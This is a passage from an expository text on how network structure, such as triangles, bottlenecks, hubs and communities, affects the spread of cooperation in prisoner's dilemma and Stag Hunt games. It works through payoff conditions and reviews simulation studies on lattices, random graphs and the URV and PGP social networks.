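This makes distance an unlikely explanation of the lattice's advantage. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of triangles, because a lightly rewired lattice also keeps its squares, straight fronts and two-dimensional layout. If triangles are the cause, cooperation should rise steadily as they become more common, but at each degree Roca and colleagues compared only networks with about as many triangles as the lattice and networks with almost none.

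### Clustering in between

Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, built networks with intermediate amounts of clustering and found that cooperation often doesn't rise steadily with clustering. They started from an ordered network, repeatedly cut two links, and reconnected the four players in different pairs, which leaves every player's degree unchanged. They accepted or rejected each swap according to its effect on the clustering coefficient, and so could bring the coefficient to any desired value. The starting networks were two-dimensional lattices of degree 4, 6 or 8, and rings in which each player is linked to the nearest few players on either side. Most of the results are for unconditional imitation.

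Their game has a single parameter, because they set S to 1 − T. It is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T is above 1, and a harsher one than Nowak and May's, since a cooperator now loses by meeting a defector. Take a cooperator with c cooperating neighbours out of k, linked to a defector with d cooperating neighbours. The cooperator earns more if

c + (k − c)(1 − T) > dT.

The left side equals k − (k − c)T. Writing n for c − d, the cooperator's lead in cooperating neighbours, turns the condition into

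T < k / (k − n).

The inequality is reversed in the paper, but this version follows from its payoffs. With eight neighbours, a lead of one is enough up to T = 8/7, a lead of two up to 4/3, and a lead of three up to 8/5. Nothing changes between these values, so the final level of cooperation changes in steps as T rises.

A neighbour shared by the two players adds one to both c and d, so it doesn't change the lead. On the Moore lattice, two linked players share at least two neighbours, so the lead can't exceed four, while on a graph of degree 8 without triangles it can reach six. The links that give a convert cooperating neighbours therefore also limit a cooperator's lead over the defector it might convert.

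In the simulations, cooperators survived only where a lead of one or two was enough. This agrees with the calculation for straight fronts, where the cooperator's lead is two on the lattices of degree 6 and 8. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman therefore studied two values of T, one that requires a lead of one and another that requires a lead of two.

When half the players cooperated at the start, some cooperators always survived, and the ordered network always ended with more of them than the fully random one. This agrees with Roca and colleagues. Between these two extremes, many of the curves, including all those for rings, rose and fell as the clustering coefficient increased. On a ring, swapping very few links caused an abrupt drop in cooperation, although nearly all the triangles remained. At the same degree, T and clustering coefficient, networks that had started as rings also had fewer cooperators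 than those that had started as lattices. The two families had similar levels of cooperation only when clustering was very low. So even with degree held fixed, the clustering coefficient doesn't determine how much cooperation survives.

When only a tenth of the players cooperated at the start, cooperators survived in more runs on random graphs than on ordered networks. Among the runs in which they survived, however, their final share was again larger on ordered networks. A probabilistic copying rule gave a similar pattern on rings of degree 8. At moderate temptation, average cooperation was higher on ordered networks when half the players cooperated at the start, but higher on random graphs when only a tenth did.

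### Small groups and stray cooperators

When few players cooperate at the start, cooperation does better on the random graph than on the lattice, because the lattice's triangles let a single defector exploit several members of a small group at once. For example, with T = 1.1, S = −0.1 and eight neighbours per player, three cooperators might occupy three cells of a 2 by 2 square on the Moore lattice. Each has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The defector in the fourth cell is next to all three and earns 3.3, so all three copy it. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found that groups of three fail in every arrangement on the lattices of degree 6 and 8.

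Suppose that on a random graph one cooperator is linked to two others. The middle cooperator again earns 1.4, but each defector around the group is linked to only one of its members and earns 1.1. The defectors linked to the middle cooperator copy it, and the group grows into a star of nine, with one cooperator linked to eight others.

On the lattice a group needs four members. In a full 2 by 2 square, each cooperator earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the best-placed defectors earn 2.2. All twelve surrounding defectors convert in the first round, and the group keeps growing. But squares are rare when cooperators are. If a fraction p of N players cooperate, the chance that a lattice contains at least one square is roughly

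1 − (1 − p⁴)^N.

For 1,000 players, a tenth of them cooperators, this is about 10%. For the random graph, Kuperman and Risau-Gusman estimate how often a cooperator starts with more cooperating neighbours than any of the defectors next to it. For the same start, their formula gives about 2%, or two of the 100 cooperators, so the chance that at least one cooperator survives the first round is nearly 90%.

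The star of nine survives but stops growing, because its outer players have only one cooperating neighbour each and earn less than the defectors beyond them. It can grow again if two of its outer players happen to be linked, which forms a triangle. Each of the two then has a second cooperating neighbour and earns 1.4, which is enough to convert its six defecting neighbours. A link between the outer players of two different stars has the same effect. On the random graph, some populations therefore ended up dominated by cooperators, while others kept only a few stars. Smaller groups can survive on a random graph than on a lattice, but whether they spread depends on where they are in the graph, whereas all locations on a lattice are equivalent.

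In the simulations of Roca and colleagues with unconditional imitation, the starting share of cooperators hardly mattered, but it was never below a third. At that share, their 10,000 players contained about 120 two-by-two squares of cooperators. If only a tenth had cooperated, there would have been one on average. Where temptation is high enough to require a lead of two, the smallest block that grows is 2 by 3, and with a tenth cooperating only about one population in fifty would contain one. By this reasoning, a sparse start should be less of a problem on larger lattices. But Kuperman and Risau-Gusman report no dependence on size between 1,000 and 10,000 players, so the reasoning may be incomplete.

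The formula for squares treats each group as if it were alone among defectors, and it predicts more successful populations than the simulations produced. A stray cooperator can ruin a group that would otherwise have grown. In the 2 by 2 square, a defector facing one side earns 2.2 from two members. If a stray cooperator stands on the far side of that defector, the defector earns 3.3, which is more than the members' 2.5, and the two members next to it defect. Two strays on opposite sides of the square can destroy it in a single round. The strays gain nothing from this, since a lone cooperator earns −0.8 and starts to defect at the same time.

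On a random graph, a defector is usually linked to only one member of a group of cooperators. To earn 3.3, it would also need two cooperating neighbours from outside the group. A group of four in which one cooperator is linked to the other three is therefore harder to break up than a square on the lattice. Groups of three are more fragile, because a defector with just one cooperating neighbour from outside the group earns 2.2, while the cooperator in the middle of the group earns 1.4.

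Scattered cooperators therefore harm nearby cooperators by raising the payoffs of neighbouring defectors, even though clusters can also grow from them. Triangles make this worse when clusters are small, because a defector who benefits from a scattered cooperator is likely to be in contact with several members of the cluster. Once a cluster is large and has members surrounded only by cooperators, triangles help it expand. This is why the effect of triangles can change sign with the starting share of cooperators.

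### Adding links to a ring

The smallest changes had the largest effects in the rings. In *Random topologies and the emergence of cooperation*, Vilone, Sánchez and Gómez-Gardeñes (2010) started from a ring and linked each unconnected pair of players with probability p, without removing any links. The network was therefore a plain ring at p = 0 and a well-mixed population at p = 1. They set S = 0 and started with half the players cooperating.

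In the simplest ring, each player has one neighbour on either side. Under unconditional imitation, no defector ever becomes a cooperator, because a defector next to a cooperator earns at least T, while that cooperator earns at most 1. Cooperators therefore cannot spread. They survive only in runs of at least three, where the middle one earns 2 and the two at the ends imitate it. About 14% of the players were still cooperating when the population stopped changing.

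Adding links changed this greatly. With 1,000 players and T = 1.05, cooperation was high for every p from 0.002 to 0.2. At T = 1.25, it was high only from 0.002 to 0.02. Both ranges start at about the point where the added links become as numerous as the original ones. As p approached 1, cooperation disappeared, as it must in a well-mixed population. The replicator rule gave a similar pattern with less cooperation.

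The clustering coefficient of such a network is roughly p, so at p = 0.01 only about one in a hundred pairs of a player's neighbours is linked. Cooperators can evidently flourish with almost no triangles, and Vilone and colleagues stress that the mechanism has nothing to do with clustering. But their experiment doesn't hold degree fixed. At p = 0.01 the average player has about 12 neighbours, up from two, and some have many more. They attribute the rise in cooperation to these hubs, since a hub that cooperates can earn enough to be copied by many others.

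On a wider ring, with two neighbours on either side, the clustering coefficient is 1/2, and about 96% of the players ended up cooperating at T = 1.05 without any added links. Where a long row of cooperators meets a long row of defectors, the first defector earns 2T = 2.1 from the last two cooperators, while the second-to-last cooperator earns 3. The first defector therefore switches to cooperation, and the border moves by one player per round. The same happens for any T below 3/2. A small number of added links reduced the share of cooperators considerably, and it recovered only when the added links outnumbered the original ones.

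This matches the abrupt drop that Kuperman and Risau-Gusman saw on their rings, where the number of neighbours did stay the same. They attribute the drop to the shape of the ring. A row of cooperators can expand only at its two ends, so a few changed links at each end may stop it altogether, even though almost every triangle is still in place. On a two-dimensional lattice, a front that gets stuck in one place can keep advancing on either side, which would explain why Roca and colleagues could rewire their lattices lightly without any loss of cooperation.

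### Cooperation without triangles

Triangles are a good explanation of why cooperation spreads further on lattices of degree 6 and 8 than on random graphs when many players cooperate at the start. They can't explain differences between networks without triangles. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found that the four-neighbour grid and the random regular graph of degree 4 ended with very different shares of cooperators when half the players cooperated at the start. They suggest that the shorter distances on the random graph or the short loops on the grid may be the cause, but tested neither. The small-world results are evidence against the distance explanation, though Roca and colleagues show them only for degree 8. The boundaries between outcomes coincide at degree 4, but they mark the payoffs at which the outcome changes, and the number of cooperators between them can still differ.

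Triangles also don't explain why a population on a network without triangles can stop changing while both strategies remain. Suppose three cooperators form a straight line on the four-neighbour grid, again with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. The middle one earns 1.8 and the defectors beside it earn 1.1, so those defectors switch to cooperation and the line becomes a cross of five. The four arms of the cross now earn 0.7 each. The defectors in the corners between the arms earn 2.2 and those beyond the tips earn 1.1, so they all keep defecting because the cooperators next to them earn less. The arms keep cooperating because the player in the centre earns 4. The cross therefore stays the same unless changes elsewhere on the grid reach it.

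Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found that some populations ended with a few such cooperators, both on the four-neighbour grid and on random graphs. These cooperators persist because the competition around them has stopped, and they would count as survivors of network reciprocity even though cooperation never spread. Extra links can restart a stalled competition. Vilone and colleagues propose that short-cuts could undo topological traps by adding redundant paths.

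## How a bottleneck stops a strategy from spreading

On lattices and random regular graphs, the groups of cooperators that form early in a Stag Hunt can grow until everyone cooperates. Along the line S = −T, this happens for T between about 0.5 and 0.7. On one of the social networks that Roca and colleagues studied in 2010, topological traps stopped this growth and left the population divided between cooperators and defectors.

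A topological trap is a local part of a network where a strategy stops spreading, so cooperators and defectors persist side by side. The traps Roca and colleagues described are bottleneck traps, which occur at a bridging node or link with no other path around it.

### An idea from language competition

The term "topological trap" comes from research on how populations come to share a language or an opinion. *Anomalous lifetime distributions and topological traps in ordering dynamics* (Castelló, Toivonen and colleagues, 2007) compared two models. In the voter model, everyone holds one of two options, such as languages A and B, and copies a random neighbour. The AB model, introduced in *Ordering dynamics with two non-excluding options* (Castelló, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2006), adds bilinguals. Someone who speaks only A must become bilingual before they can drop A and speak only B. Neither model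 includes payoffs or gives one language an advantage.

Castelló and colleagues ran both models on artificial social networks with closely knit communities. In the voter model, the communities hardly affected the time to reach agreement. In the AB model, some runs finished quickly while others got stuck, with one community holding on to the minority language. Of the runs still unfinished at any given late time, about one in twenty were still unfinished when ten times as much time had passed. The communities that held out had few links to the rest of the network, and the researchers said they acted like topological traps. According to *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* (2012), bilinguals ended up on the borders, connecting communities that spoke different languages. The long delays disappeared when Castelló and colleagues randomly rewired the links, which kept each node's number of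 links the same but destroyed the communities.

In *Broad lifetime distributions for ordering dynamics in complex networks* (2008), Toivonen, Castelló and colleagues then looked for the structures responsible for the long delays. They gave everyone in a small group language B, kept the group's outside neighbours at A, and measured how long B survived. B lasted a long time on branches, which are tree-like pieces attached to the rest of the network at one node, and longer still if the branch forked. Removing all the branches from sparse random networks removed the long delays. B also lasted in cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, particularly if the clique had many internal links and few external ones.

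The branches, forks and cliques reappear in the 2010 paper, and Roca and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. Three of them had also worked on *Mesoscopic structure conditions the emergence of cooperation on social networks*, which traced differences in cooperation between two social networks to local hubs and sparse links between communities. In the language model, a community surrounded by another language eventually switches to it, because people may adopt the language of any neighbour. But in the game, a strategy can remain blocked forever under unconditional imitation and the replicator rule, because players never copy a neighbour who earned less.

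### A link that cooperation crosses in one direction

The simplest trap is a single link between a cooperator and a defector. Suppose the cooperator has k neighbours and all the others cooperate, while all the defector's other neighbours defect. The cooperator earns k − 1 from its cooperating neighbours and S from the defector. The defector earns T from the cooperator and nothing from anyone else. The defector can therefore copy the cooperator only if

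k − 1 + S > T, or k > T − S + 1.

With T = 1.4 and S = −0.4, the threshold degree is 2.8. A cooperator of degree 3 earns 1.6, enough to convert a defector earning 1.4, but a cooperator of degree 2 earns only 0.6. Cooperation can therefore spread across a link from a player of degree 3 to a player of degree 2, but not in the other direction.

The condition doesn't depend on the defector's degree, because mutual defection has a payoff of 0 and extra defecting neighbours therefore add nothing to a defector's total. A cooperator, however, gains 1 from each extra cooperating neighbour. In the prisoner's dilemma square the threshold lies between 2 and 4, so a cooperator of degree 4 or more always meets the condition, one of degree 3 meets it in half of the square, and one of degree 2 never meets it.

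### Beyond the first convert

After a strategy crosses one link, it still has to cross the next ones. Suppose Fay is a cooperator with five neighbours, four of whom always cooperate. Her fifth neighbour, Gus, is linked to Hal, who is linked to Ivy, and so on along a branch of defectors. The payoffs are again T = 1.4 and S = −0.4.

Fay earns 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 and Gus earns 1.4, so under unconditional imitation Gus starts to cooperate. In the next round, the payoffs are:

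| Player | Strategy | Payoff | Best-paid neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | Cooperates | 5 | A cooperator |
| Gus | Cooperates | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | Fay, with 5 |
| Hal | Defects | 1.4 | Gus, with 0.6 |
| Ivy | Defects | 0 | Hal, with 1.4 |

Gus earns less than Hal, but he keeps cooperating because Fay earns more than either of them. Hal can't see Fay's payoff. His only cooperating neighbour is Gus, who earns less than he does, so Hal keeps defecting. Gus copies Fay's strategy but doesn't gain the neighbours that make it profitable. The five-person example, in which Dan cooperated while Eve kept defecting, had the same structure.

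In general, the first convert on a branch earns 1 + S and the next player earns T, so cooperation continues only if

T < 1 + S.

In a prisoner's dilemma T is above 1 and S is below 0, so this never holds. If Gus has two neighbours further out instead of one, he earns 1 + 2S as a cooperator, and the condition for this bifurcation becomes

T < 1 + 2S.

Cooperation can spread to a node with n onward neighbours if T < 1 + nS, so forks make a branch harder for cooperation to enter whenever S is negative. In a Stag Hunt with T = 0.4 and S = −0.4, for example, cooperation passes along a plain branch (n = 1), where a new cooperator earns 0.6, but stops at a fork (n = 2), where it earns 0.2.

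Cliques can block cooperation too, although they are full of triangles. Consider a clique of six defectors, two of whom each have a link to a well-paid cooperator outside. These two convert, and each earns 1 from outside, 1 from the other, and 4S from the remaining members. The remaining members earn 2T each. They convert only if

2 + 4S > 2T, or T < 1 + 2S,

which is the condition for the bifurcation. Roca and colleagues also give a condition for the first two to cooperate, k > 4S, where k is the outside cooperator's income from its other neighbours. As printed it always holds when S is negative. The payoffs imply a stricter one: the outside cooperator must earn more than T to convert its neighbour in the clique, and more than 2T to keep it cooperating once the other members are exploiting it.

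The calculation extends to a clique of m players with g such entrances. The converts earn g + (m − g)S each and the others earn gT, so cooperation takes over if

T < 1 + S(m − g)/g.

More entrances make this condition easier to meet in a Stag Hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, no number of entrances is enough if each has only one outside supporter. This result agrees with the simulations of Szabó and colleagues on separate groups of four, where cooperators died out at any T above 1.

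### Frozen and flickering borders

Under unconditional imitation, the border between Gus and Hal is frozen, but it can also freeze farther out. If Hal and Ivy had cooperated from the start, Ivy would earn 0.6 and the defector beyond her would earn 1.4. But Ivy would keep cooperating because Hal, between two cooperators, would earn 2. The border's final position therefore depends partly on who cooperates at the start.

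Under the replicator rule, players look at one random neighbour, so Fay can't always keep Gus cooperating. When he cooperates, he looks at Hal half the time and copies him with probability 0.8/(2 × 1.8), so he switches to defection about once in nine rounds. When he defects, he looks at Fay half the time and copies her with probability 2.2/(5 × 1.8), so he switches back about once in eight. In the long run, Gus cooperates in about 52% of rounds. He never earns more than Hal while cooperating or more than Fay while defecting, so Hal always defects and Fay always cooperates.

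Roca and colleagues describe such structures in isolation as frozen forever under both rules. Under the replicator rule, this is true of the players on either side of Gus, but not of Gus himself. The inequality that prevents Hal from copying Gus, T > 1 + S, also allows Gus to copy Hal. *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* describes a similar endless cycle at a bridging player in a related game. The cooperators on one side convert the player, the defectors on the other side convert it back, and neither strategy spreads past it.

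The replicator rule also moves the border. If cooperation had initially extended to Ivy, she would eventually copy the defector beyond her, and Hal would then copy her. Defection would advance down the branch until it reached Gus. So when T is above 1 + S, cooperators lose the thinly connected stretches of the network and survive only where they have enough support.

### Unequal degrees and missing detours

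Roca and colleagues attribute traps to the combination of unequal degrees between neighbours and a lack of redundant paths. Unequal degrees let the two strategies hold different parts of the network. Fay keeps cooperating because she has many cooperating neighbours, and Gus fails to pass cooperation on because he has few. On a ring, everyone has two neighbours, and at any border between long rows of cooperators and defectors, the cooperator earns 1 + S and the defector earns T. The strategy that earns more at one such border earns more at all of them, so it tends to keep advancing under the replicator rule. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) analyses a closely related rule mathematically and suggests that the two strategies can't coexist on a ring except at special payoffs.

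A bottleneck requires Fay to have more cooperating neighbours than Gus, which can happen even on a graph where everyone has the same degree. If every player had eight neighbours and the graph had no short loops, a new convert would still have only one cooperating neighbour and would earn 1 + 7S. This is why the stars that Segovia-Martin found on random regular graphs persist.

The lack of detours matters because it leaves each convert with only one cooperating neighbour. Suppose Hal gains a link to Kim, a cooperator who, like Fay, has four other cooperating neighbours. Hal now earns 2.8 by exploiting both Gus and Kim, but Kim earns 3.6, so under unconditional imitation he copies her. With two cooperating neighbours, he then earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, which is more than Ivy's 1.4, so Ivy converts as well. She has only Hal to support her and earns 0.6, so the border freezes again just beyond her,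 two places further along than before Hal gained the link.

A convert with two cooperating neighbours and one onward link passes cooperation on if T < 2 + S, which holds in half of the prisoner's dilemma square. If only one of its neighbours cooperates, it never passes cooperation on. The explanation based on triangles also depends on how many cooperating neighbours a convert reliably has. A triangle supplies the second one immediately, but Kim's link shows that a detour can supply it without a triangle.

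A second route doesn't always help cooperation spread. In the Stag Hunt with T = 0.4 and S = −0.4, cooperation spreads along a plain branch. If the far end of the branch is also attached to cooperators, cooperation spreads from both ends and may leave a single defector in between. That defector earns 0.8 from its two neighbours, who earn only 0.6 each, so under unconditional imitation it never converts. A second route removes a trap only if it brings in support for cooperation faster than it gives the defector more cooperators to exploit.

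### Many thresholds, one gradual decline

In a well-mixed Stag Hunt that starts with half the players cooperating, the outcome changes abruptly along the line S = −T. Everyone ends up cooperating if T is below 1/2 and nobody does if it is above. Bottlenecks replace this single threshold with many, because each one gives way at its own value of T. Substituting S = −T into the conditions gives:

| Structure | Cooperation passes if | Along S = −T |
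|---|---|---|
| Link from a cooperator of degree 3 | T − S < 2 | T < 1 |
| Plain branch | T < 1 + S | T < 1/2 |
| Fork with two onward links | T < 1 + 2S | T < 1/3 |
| Fork with three onward links | T < 1 + 3S | T < 1/4 |
| Clique of six with two entrances | T < 1 + 2S | T < 1/3 |
| Clique of m with g entrances | T < 1 + S(m − g)/g | T < g/m |

The last row reflects the fact that a clique is a small well-mixed population. Along this line, such a population needs more than a fraction T of cooperators to reach full cooperation, and the entrances supply a fraction g/m.

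A hypothetical network of 1,000 players has a cooperating core of 400 and three defecting regions of 200 each. Plain branches connect the core to the first region, two-way forks to the second and three-way forks to the third. If T is below 1/4, cooperation spreads to all three regions and everyone cooperates. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the region behind the three-way forks keeps defecting, so about 80% of players cooperate. This falls to about 60% between 1/3 and 1/2, and to about 40% above 1/2, until T is high enough for the core itself to give way. A real network has many more kinds of bottleneck, so cooperation falls in smaller steps that are closer together. This is how Roca and colleagues explain why cooperation on their divided network declined smoothly as T rose instead of collapsing at one point. Toivonen and colleagues had found something similar for the time to agreement in the language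 model. Networks of identical cliques with equal numbers of outside links had a typical time to agreement, but networks with a mixture of cliques that held out for different lengths of time did not.

The sign of S determines which games produce these traps. In the Harmony game, T is below 1 and S is above 0, so cooperation always passes. In the Snowdrift game S is also positive, so forks help cooperation spread instead of blocking it. With T = 1.8 and S = 0.5, a convert on a plain branch earns 1.5 and fails to convert the next player, but a convert at a fork earns 2 and succeeds. Because Snowdrift games normally produce a mixed population even without bottlenecks, the effect of bottlenecks is noticeable mainly in the Stag Hunt and parts of the prisoner's dilemma.

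### What a trap preserves

A bottleneck can protect either strategy. Suppose Fay belongs to a large cooperating community and the branch leads to an equally large community of defectors. With T = 1.4 and S = −0.4, a well-mixed population would lose all its cooperators. Here Fay's only defecting neighbour is Gus, who earns 1.4 to her 3.6, so her community keeps cooperating however many defectors are at the other end of the branch.

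Suppose the same people play a Stag Hunt with T = 0.6 and S = −0.6, and Fay's community makes up 80% of the population. In a well-mixed population, cooperation would take over, because 80% is above the threshold of 60%. On the network, Gus switches to cooperation and earns 0.4, but Hal earns 0.6 and keeps defecting, so the community behind him never changes. Its members earn nothing from one another, although they could earn 1 from each neighbour if they all cooperated. If Fay's community made up only 40% of the population, the same bottleneck would save cooperators who would have disappeared in a well-mixed population.

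Roca and colleagues present traps mainly as a cause of coordination failure, in which part of the population stays dissatisfied because the better outcome can't spread to it. They focus on the Stag Hunt, where universal cooperation is stable and best for everyone, so anything that stops cooperation from spreading looks like an obstacle. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010), a simulation study of such games, also found that populations on social networks sometimes settled into a mixture of strategies, and that communities contributed to this. But Roca and colleagues recognise that blocking can be useful, and suggest that bottlenecks might keep systemic risk from spreading through a financial network. Segovia-Martin instead emphasises the protective effect, and applies the term "trap" to small groups that sustain cooperation when the temptation to defect is high.

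Whether a trap explains cooperation depends on what the network is compared with. A well-mixed population playing a prisoner's dilemma would have no cooperators, so traps that keep some alive behind a bottleneck are a source of network reciprocity by that comparison. Compared with a network that has the same degrees but more detours, traps may raise or lower the level of cooperation, depending on which strategy would have spread through the detours.

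Traps also don't explain how cooperators first get enough support. If only two of Fay's five neighbours cooperated, she would earn 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, less than a defector who exploits only her, and she might defect before the bottleneck could protect anyone. When half the players cooperate at random, a cooperator with five neighbours has a 50% chance of starting with the three cooperating neighbours she needs to earn more than such a defector, while one with ten neighbours needs four and has an 83% chance. Well-connected players are therefore the most likely starting points for a group of cooperators, but the group has to form by chance or growth before a bottleneck can protect it.

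## Rewiring two real social networks

The most direct attempt to separate the effects of triangles from those of bottlenecks began with two real social networks. In *Mesoscopic structure conditions the emergence of cooperation on social networks* (2008), Sergi Lozano, Alex Arenas and Angel Sánchez ran the prisoner's dilemma on both and got very different results, although the networks are similar on several standard measures.

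One network covers email at the University Rovira i Virgili (URV) in Tarragona, Spain, and links two people if each has written to the other. The other covers users of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program, who sign one another's keys to confirm who owns them. It links two users if each has signed the other's key.

| | URV (email) | PGP (key signing) |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,133 | 10,680 |
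| Clustering coefficient, averaged over players | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Correlation between the degrees of linked players | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Average degree | 9.62 | 4.55 |

The first paper omits the average degrees, but a companion study, *Community connectivity and heterogeneity* (Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez, 2008), reports them. The email users have about twice as many neighbours on average as people in the other network, so the two networks are less alike than the researchers suggest.

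Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez set S to 0, started with half the players cooperating, used unconditional imitation, and averaged 1,000 runs for each value of T. On URV, the share of cooperators fell from nearly 100% at T just above 1 to about 15% near T = 2. On PGP, it varied by at most 10%, except at T = 2.

They then rewired both networks by repeatedly picking two players at random and swapping one neighbour of each. This keeps every player's degree but destroys most other structure. The rewired networks had very similar levels of cooperation, although one still had twice the average degree of the other. The difference in cooperation between URV and PGP must therefore come mainly from how the links are arranged.

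PGP had fewer cooperators than its rewired version at low temptation and more at high temptation. The pattern was reversed in URV. Bottlenecks should produce the PGP pattern, because they mostly protect defectors at low temptation and cooperators at high temptation.

The trap conditions also suggest why cooperation on PGP hardly depended on T. When S is 0, cooperation passes along a branch or through a fork of any size only if T is below 1. A cooperator of degree 3 whose other neighbours cooperate can convert a defector at the edge of a defecting region if T is below 2. Varying T between 1 and 2 therefore doesn't affect whether either condition is met. Defectors who exploit several cooperators at once have thresholds in this range, such as 3/2, so the explanation works only if these defectors matter little on PGP, which is plausible because most players there have few neighbours.

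### Communities with and without hubs

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez looked for the explanation in the networks' communities, which are groups with many links inside and few to the outside. In URV, the communities have many links to one another, and members of the same community have similar numbers of neighbours. In PGP, the communities have few links to one another, and many contain a local hub, a player with far more links inside the community than the other members have.

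They argue that a local hub stabilises its community in two ways. Most members are direct neighbours of the hub and tend to copy it. If a less connected member copies an outsider instead, the hub's influence makes it harder for the new strategy to spread to the rest.

To test this, they built artificial networks of 10,000 players in 75 communities, with or without local hubs and with few or many links between communities. On networks with hubs and few links between communities, like PGP, about half the players cooperated at every level of temptation, the same share as at the start. On networks without hubs and with many links between communities, like URV, cooperation fell more steeply than on URV itself. The clustering coefficients of the artificial networks were only 0.03 to 0.09, so the contrast between URV and PGP doesn't depend on the real networks' many triangles.

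The two mixed designs show that having few links between communities is not enough to sustain cooperation. Without hubs, sparsely linked communities lost cooperation sharply as T rose, apparently because too few cooperators survived inside them for a bottleneck to protect. Cooperation remained high in the design with hubs and many links between communities. The researchers concluded that hubs do more to keep cooperation steady as temptation rises, while links between communities do more to raise its level. Simulations of the two real networks with the replicator rule showed qualitatively the same contrast as those with unconditional imitation.

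In the companion paper, Lozano and colleagues tested how well each network contains defection. They started with everyone cooperating and turned the most central players, those on the largest number of shortest paths between others, into defectors. On URV, a single defector was enough to make the whole population defect if temptation was high. On PGP, this took about 2,670 defectors, a quarter of the population, because defection rarely spread beyond the community where it started.

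On URV, the share of cooperators also rose and fell at about the same time in different communities, while on PGP the timing differed from one community to the next. Both findings suggest that strategies spread easily between communities on URV and with difficulty on PGP. They do not show whether the obstacle is the small number of links, the position of the hubs or some finer feature of the network.

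### A lasting mixture in the Stag Hunt

In 2010 Roca and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the earlier papers, extended the comparison to all four types of game. They used the same grid of games and procedure as the 2008 lattice simulations, with 100 runs of 10,000 rounds for each game, and tried both unconditional imitation and the replicator rule.

The clearest difference appeared in the Stag Hunt. On lattices and random graphs, the population usually ends up all cooperating or all defecting, and the switch from one outcome to the other is abrupt. On PGP, the share of cooperators declined gradually as the game became less favourable to them. Both copying rules gave this result.

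Roca and colleagues found that all runs of the same game on PGP ended with similar mixtures of cooperators and defectors, and that longer runs did not change these mixtures. The gradual decline in average cooperation therefore did not come from averaging runs that ended in full cooperation with runs that ended in full defection, which could give an average of 50% without any population being mixed.

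On URV, lasting mixtures appeared only in a small range of games, and rewiring the network while keeping degrees did not significantly change the results. On PGP, the same rewiring removed the mixtures. Degrees alone are therefore unlikely to explain the mixtures on PGP, since the rewired network has the same uneven degrees as the original.

### What each rewiring keeps

To find out which feature of PGP produces the mixtures, Roca and colleagues used stricter rewirings, which keep more of the original network. Mahadevan, Krioukov and colleagues developed the method in *Systematic Topology Analysis and Generation Using Degree Correlations* to generate realistic maps of the internet.

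The five-person network from the beginning, a triangle of Ada, Ben and Cleo with a tail from Cleo through Dan to Eve, illustrates the levels:

| A rewiring that keeps | preserves the number of | In the five-person network |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | neighbours of each player | One player of degree 1, three of degree 2, one of degree 3 |
| Pairs | links between players of any two given degrees | One 1–2 link, one 2–2 link, three 2–3 links |
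| Triples | chains and triangles with any given combination of degrees | One 1–2–3 chain, two 2–3–2 chains, one 2–2–3 triangle |

Suppose a swap replaces the links Ada–Cleo and Dan–Eve with Ada–Dan and Cleo–Eve. Everyone's degree stays the same, but the triangle becomes a square and Eve is now linked to Cleo, the player with the most neighbours. A rewiring that preserves degree pairs excludes this swap, because Eve's link used to join degrees 1 and 2 and now joins degrees 1 and 3.

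The strict rewiring would allow replacing Ada–Ben and Dan–Eve with Ada–Dan and Ben–Eve, but the result is again a triangle with a tail, in which Ben and Dan have traded places. Only one shape fits the pair counts of this small network, so no rewiring that keeps those counts can change the shape. A strict rewiring can therefore make many swaps and change very little, which matters for interpreting the results on PGP.

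Roca and colleagues ran most of these tests along the diagonal S = −T of the Stag Hunt square:

| Rewiring of PGP | Lasting mixtures afterwards |
|---|---|
| Keeps degrees | Gone |
| Keeps pairs | Nearly gone, except close to T = 0.6 |
| Keeps triples | Practically the same as before |
| Keeps pairs, and moves only links of players with degree 7 or less | Mostly gone |
| Keeps pairs, and targets only players with a higher-degree neighbour | Nearly gone |
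| Keeps pairs, and targets only the other players | Slightly reduced |
| Keeps pairs and the number of triangles | Gone |

### Pairs and triples

Roca and colleagues consider unequal degrees one of two ingredients necessary for a trap. The pair-keeping rewiring leaves PGP with the same number of links between players of degree 2 and players of degree 10, and likewise for every other pair of degrees, yet the mixtures nearly disappear. Links between players of unequal degree are therefore not enough to cause the mixtures. The cause must involve how links fit together over longer stretches of the network, as it does if the other ingredient is a lack of detours.

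Mixtures disappear when a rewiring breaks up the triples and survive when it keeps them, and Roca and colleagues conclude that the triples are the cause. They note that the number of swaps in the rewiring that kept triples was still significant. But they also report that after more than 10,000 of these swaps, PGP was almost identical to the original, including its communities, so nearly any effect of the original network would survive such a rewiring, whatever its cause.

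Jamakovic, Mahadevan and colleagues had already noticed how little this rewiring changes PGP. In *How Small Are Building Blocks of Complex Networks* (2009), they compared the network with rewired versions that kept its triples. These had nearly the same frequencies of all six connected arrangements of four players, very similar community sizes, and about the same distances between players.

There are two possible reasons for this. The triple counts may be so restrictive that every network with the same counts resembles PGP, which is how Jamakovic and colleagues interpret their result. Or the swaps may fail to reach the networks that look different. Orsini, Mitrović Dankulov and colleagues (2015) warn in *Quantifying randomness in real networks* that no known type of swap is guaranteed to reach every network with the same triples. A rewiring that starts from PGP may therefore stay within a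 small group of unusual networks close to it.

In either case, the survival of the mixtures is weak evidence about triples. Their loss under the pair-keeping rewiring is much better evidence, because that rewiring changes the network greatly. The triple result also may not generalise, since *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* later found that traps in a related game dissolved even when the triples stayed the same.

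### Players with few neighbours

Roca and colleagues also tried the pair-keeping rewiring on only the links of players with at most seven neighbours, and this removed most of the mixtures. Although these players make up more than 80% of PGP's players, they have less than half of all link ends, and the hubs' links to one another remain in place.

The change was greatest below T = 0.6, where the number of cooperators rose as the rewiring extended to players with higher degrees. In this range, the original arrangement had therefore protected defectors, as cooperation spread through the network but could not reach some players with few neighbours.

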